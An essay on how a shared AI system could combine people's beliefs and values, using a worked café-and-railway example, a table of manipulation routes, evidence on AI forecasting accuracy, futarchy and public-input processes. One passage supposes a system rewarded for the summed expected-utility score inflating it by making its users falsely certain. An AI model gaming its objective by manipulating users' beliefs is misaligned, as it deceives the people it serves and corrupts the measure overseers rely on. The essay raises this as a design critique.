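A developer who knew exactly what every user believed and wanted would still have to choose a rule for combining them. Rules that count people equally can lead to different decisions from the same beliefs and preferences.

### Two cafés and a railway station

Ana and Ben own neighbouring cafés and share an AI system that manages both. A railway station may open nearby next year (event $E$). Ana gives $E$ a probability of 0.8, and Ben gives it 0.2. The system can leave the cafés as they are, which is worth 0 to both, or carry out one of two plans.

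Plan A is a bet between Ana and Ben on whether the station opens. If it opens, Ana gains 7 units of utility and Ben loses 7, and if it doesn't, the reverse happens. Either way, the paperwork lowers each person's utility by 1. Plan B enlarges both cafés, which is worthwhile only if the station opens.

| | Station opens | Station doesn't open | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (bet) | Ana 6, Ben −8 | Ana −8, Ben 6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
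| Plan B (enlarge) | Ana 4, Ben 4 | Ana −2, Ben −2 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system adds up the value each person expects under their own beliefs, the bet scores 6.4 and enlarging scores 2.0, so it arranges the bet. Ana and Ben both like the bet best, so any rule that satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle leads to the same choice.

If the system averages their beliefs and adds up their utilities, it gives the station a probability of 0.5. The bet is then worth −2, because the paperwork lowers their total utility by 2 whoever wins. Enlarging is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the system enlarges the cafés.

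Now suppose the system ignores both beliefs and uses its own forecast of 0.3. Enlarging is worth 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 4 = −0.4, and the bet is still worth −2, so the system does nothing.

The no-betting test approves neither plan. The bet fails because no shared belief would make both Ana and Ben want it. She would want it only if they gave the station a probability above 4/7, and he would want it only if they gave it one below 3/7. Enlarging fails because Ben doesn't want it. But if Ana paid him 1, whatever happened, to agree to enlarging, she would expect 1.8 and he would expect 0.2. The deal would then pass, because both would want it under any shared probability above one half.

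The choice of rule therefore involves two separate issues. The first is whether the system has to judge each plan by a single belief. If it does, and it counts Ana and Ben equally, it rejects the bet whatever that belief is. The system needs a good forecast only for the second issue, which is whether the station's probability is above 1/3, the point at which enlarging breaks even.

### If the system can find out first

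Suppose the system can wait until the railway company announces its decision. With fixed equal weights, it then enlarges the cafés if the station is going to open and does nothing otherwise. Nobody ends up worse off than if the system had done nothing. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 in total by the system's own forecast, so it should wait unless the delay would reduce the total by more than that.

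Critch's rule, which shifts weight toward whoever predicted the observations better, leads to a different policy. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights and the station is going to open, their weights become 0.4 and 0.1. Enlarging scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 2 and the bet scores 0.4 × 6 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.6, so the system enlarges the cafés. If the station is not going to open, the weights are 0.1 and 0.4. The bet scores 0.4 × 6 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.6 and doing nothing scores 0, so the system makes Ana pay Ben. By then everyone knows there will be no station, and the payment leaves them worse off by 2 in total.

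Equal starting weights are also less neutral than they sound. Before the announcement, Ana expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 from this policy, and Ben expects 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6. With fixed weights, she would expect 3.2 and he 0.8, so Ana would rather keep the fixed weights. She would need a starting weight above 0.6 to expect as much from Critch's rule. If her starting weight were between 0.6 and 0.75, the system would carry out the bet whatever the railway company announced, and each of them would expect 3.2.

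### What each rule needs from people

The rules also differ in what the system has to find out, how people could manipulate it, and who would have reason to complain.

| Rule | What the system must learn | How to manipulate it | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up what each person expects | How strongly each person wants each plan | Exaggerate; make people overconfident | Whoever loses the bet |
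| Average the beliefs, add the utilities | Beliefs and utilities, separately | Exaggerate either | Both, since they preferred the bet |
| System's forecast, add the utilities | Utilities only | Exaggerate utilities; influence the forecast | Ana, if the station opens |
| No-betting test | Utilities in each state, and who agrees | Hold out for a payment; invent states | Ana, because Ben can block plan B |
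| Shifting weights | Utilities, and beliefs about what the system will observe | Misreport beliefs; influence the observation | Whoever predicted badly |

Adding up what each person expects requires the least information, because the system doesn't have to separate Ana's belief from her values, although it needs a common scale for her wishes and Ben's. The drawback is that false confidence raises the score. If developers rewarded the system for this total, it could raise the bet's score from 6.4 to 12 by making Ana certain that the station would open and Ben certain that it wouldn't, even though the bet would still lose them 2.

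When the system averages beliefs, Ben has a reason to exaggerate, because he would rather do nothing than enlarge the cafés. With linear pooling, he can't get his way by lying about the probability, because even if he reported 0, the average would be 0.4, still above 1/3. With geometric pooling, reporting 0.05 is enough, because it lowers the group's probability to 0.31. Under either method, he could also lie about his utilities, for example by claiming that a pointless enlargement would lower his utility by 7 instead of 2.

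If the system uses its own forecast, nobody gains by lying about their beliefs, but they can still gain by lying about their utilities. If Ana said that a larger café beside a station was worth 6 to her instead of 4, enlarging the café would score 0.2 and the system would do it. Anyone who could raise the forecast from 0.30 to 0.34 could also get the café enlarged.

Under the no-betting test, Ben can refuse to enlarge until Ana pays him. Any payment above 0.8 would leave him better off by his own belief, but Ana would pay up to 2.8, so he could hold out for nearly all of her expected gain.

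Under the shifting rule with equal starting weights, Ana could falsely report a probability of 0.35 that the station will open. If it doesn't open, the ratio of her weight to Ben's is then 0.65 to 0.8, and the bet scores 0.8 × 6 − 0.65 × 8 = −0.4. Because the score is negative, the system no longer makes her pay him. By her real belief, the lie doubles her expected payoff from 1.6 to 3.2.

### Replacing people's beliefs with the system's

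A system that has read the planning documents may know more about the station than Ana and Ben do, which is a reason to use its forecast. Using its forecast also removes the system's incentive to make them overconfident, and a developer doesn't have to ask millions of people for probabilities that many of them have never thought about.

One objection is the argument from consent, which also applied to the duel. Ana and Ben both want the bet and would pay for it themselves, so a shared system that refuses to arrange it treats them as unfit to run their own businesses. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, commits the company to preserving individual agency and human control. That commitment doesn't settle which forecast the system should use, because a system can serve Ben's goals while ignoring his beliefs.

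Accountability is a harder problem. Suppose the system does nothing because of its 0.3 forecast, and then the station opens. Ana has missed a gain of 4, but she can't show that the forecast was wrong, since events with a probability of 0.3 happen three times in ten. She could judge the system only by a long record of similar forecasts. If the developer keeps that record private, or if the system has rarely forecast anything like a new station, she can't hold anyone responsible.

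A shared system could also lead many people to make the same mistake at once. When shopkeepers rely on their own judgement, some are too hopeful and others too gloomy. If they all used one system whose forecasts for new stations were 10 percentage points too low, they would all miss the same opportunities.

Instead of simply obeying Ana and Ben or overruling them, the system could tell them its forecast and ask them again. If Ana lowered her estimate to 0.5, the bet would be worth −1 to her and the agreement would end without anyone forbidding it. If both kept their estimates, the argument for letting them bet would be stronger, because each would know what they were disregarding. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) recommends a similar approach. It says that a system that disagrees with a user should be able to hold its view under pressure, and that if it does change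 its view, the user should be able to tell whether the change was based on reasons or merely meant to please.

OpenAI has adopted a related idea in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, under the revised version, the model should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

The system could also treat its forecast as one opinion among several. Averaging 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 equally gives about 0.43, so the system would enlarge the cafés. If Ana and Ben share the remaining belief weight equally, the forecast needs more than five sixths of the total to bring the average below 1/3. Whether it should get that much weight depends on how well AI systems forecast.

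### How well AI systems forecast

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the questions that researchers usually test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. On the questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concerned one-off events, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

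The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses a fixed human baseline. This criticism is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

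Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time avoid this weakness, and their results are similar. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points. But people still took the top four individual places. In another contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

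De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thinks AI systems are close to human performance, though he didn't a year earlier. He works with a company that builds such systems.

A system that serves the public would mostly replace the beliefs of ordinary people, who forecast less accurately than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update on the same benchmark, found that AI models had already overtaken the public, whose median forecast fell from second place to twenty-second within a year. But Ana may know things about her own street that no benchmark covers.

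Using more AI forecasters does not guarantee a better forecast. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, although the ten best bots nearly tied.

Where people already bet on a question, the system may have little to add. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compares ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they were shown. Among entrants with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price, and none clearly did better once Dominus allowed for the number tested.

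Choosing a plan usually requires a harder kind of forecast than these contests test. The chance of a station opening is the same whatever Ana and Ben do, but a city considering a new road needs to forecast traffic both with and without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts thought the systems had improved since but were still worse than top superforecasters. The experts were working on a new test.

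The same article says that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated progress in AI every year. Among the failures it counts a forecast from summer 2026, which gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. Some experts regard such misses as a single error, because progress in different areas of AI is correlated. A group that relied on these forecasts to decide how to regulate AI could therefore make the same mistake repeatedly.

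The evidence supports using AI forecasts for short-term questions with clear answers, especially when the alternative is a quick guess by someone who hasn't studied the matter. The evidence is much weaker for using them to compare policies whose effects take decades to appear.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a system of government, also called futarchy, that separates questions of value from questions of fact. Citizens would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it.

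The market would produce two estimates for each proposed policy, one of national welfare if the government adopts it and one if the government doesn't. Organisers can get each estimate by cancelling bets and returning the money when its condition isn't met. If estimated welfare is clearly higher with the policy than without it, the policy becomes law. Officials later measure welfare and settle the remaining bets.

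Hanson thinks that governments often adopt bad policies even though some people understand why they are bad, and that markets give those people a reason to speak up, because anyone who knows better than the current price can make money by correcting it. He cites racetrack odds, which improve on the predictions of racetrack experts, and the price of orange juice futures, which improves on government weather forecasts. However, predicting a horse race is much easier than predicting how a tax will affect national welfare. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) makes the proposal more concrete by working through three scenarios and 33 design issues.

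For the cafés, futarchy would combine the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities with a market probability for the station. If they were the only traders and had logarithmic utility for money, the market price would be the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, as in Blume and Easley's model. If they were equally rich, the price would be 0.5 and they would enlarge the cafés. If Ana had less than about 22 per cent of their combined wealth, the price would fall below 1/3 and they would do nothing. The richer person would therefore have more say on the facts, even though both would have an equal say on values. Hanson would answer that informed outsiders can trade too. That is reasonable for a national policy, but not for a decision about two cafés, which few outsiders would notice.

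Conditional estimates can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a market on how the economy will do if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy might help them win and then continue afterwards. Market prices would correctly reflect a link between their victory and a bad economy, even if electing them did no harm. To estimate a policy's effects, forecasters have to hold such background conditions fixed.

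AI systems could do this with less effort than people, since they can produce separate forecasts for a thousand combinations of conditions. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the idea with a strategy game, Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

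If AI systems replaced the speculators, futarchy would become a version of the rule that uses the system's own forecast. Speculators who are often wrong lose their money, and their influence with it. Without that safeguard, someone would have to track the AI systems' accuracy and reduce the influence of those that forecast badly.

Another objection is that facts and values don't separate cleanly. Tyler Cowen has said that he would bet against futarchy for this reason. Representatives who wanted a particular policy could write it into the welfare measure, for example by counting every new railway station as an increase in welfare. The market would then approve new stations whether or not they helped anyone. The separation can also fail if a policy the market approves changes how the government measures welfare.

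### What developers ask the public

AI developers have started to ask the public how their systems should behave, but OpenAI's best-documented exercise did not separate facts from values. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four replies to sensitive questions and explained their choices. They also scored criteria for judging the replies and wrote some of their own. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of a model that applied OpenAI's Model Spec.

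OpenAI doesn't mention asking participants separately what they expected each reply to lead to. The rankings therefore don't show whether a participant thinks AI systems shouldn't argue about politics or expects persuasive messages to flood the next election. The written explanations could show this if someone separated the predictions in them from the values.

When OpenAI reviewed proposed changes to the Model Spec, its staff made their own factual judgements about large-scale risks that the participants' answers could not show, such as whether looser rules would allow mass manipulation. That seems sensible, since the staff can see how people misuse the system. But participants who feared manipulation may already have ranked persuasive replies lower, so the process could count the same risk twice.

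OpenAI also writes that the disagreements among participants reveal value trade-offs and cultural divides. That may be right, but rankings alone can't show it, just as they couldn't for the medical chatbot's raters. The company says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback, so it could ask participants directly about their expectations.

Academic proposals for collective control of AI draw on *social choice theory*, the study of voting and other methods for combining preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argued that the theory should help developers decide whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. That feedback could include probabilities, which could allow developers to separate people's beliefs about facts from their values.

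More recent work usually describes the disagreement as being about values. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, presents alignment as a search for fair principles for incorporating people's diverse values. It also describes how social choice theory can show that a method of combining feedback violates desirable conditions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that developers often treat disagreement between raters as noise, when it may reflect valid but conflicting views. It also criticizes Collective Constitutional AI, a method that asks the public to help write the principles a chatbot learns from, for offering no formal guarantees about how it combines people's views.

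Both criticisms are reasonable, but any voting rule that respects unanimity would still choose the bet for the cafés, because Ana and Ben both rank it first.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes dividing the work between a citizen council and a government body. The council would consist of 100 randomly selected Americans serving for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions, documents that set out the values and directives an AI model should follow. AI companies would have to adopt one of these to win federal contracts. The government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate how models trained on each constitution performed and recommend a review when the models' capabilities changed.

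This resembles Hanson's division, with officials in place of speculators. It is easier to set up than a market, but the officials would have more influence than their role as fact-finders suggests, because they would also screen the submissions and probably help write the council's training material. The council would also be choosing whole constitutions, which contain predictions as well as values. A rule against giving medical advice, for example, may rest on the belief that people would follow bad advice instead of seeing a doctor.

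*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* raises a difficulty for any such division, which is that people also disagree about which facts matter and how. Some of Ana and Ben's neighbours might care whether the larger cafés were profitable, and others whether they kept residents awake. No forecast can settle that disagreement. People would have to decide which consequences to count before a forecaster could estimate how likely each one was.
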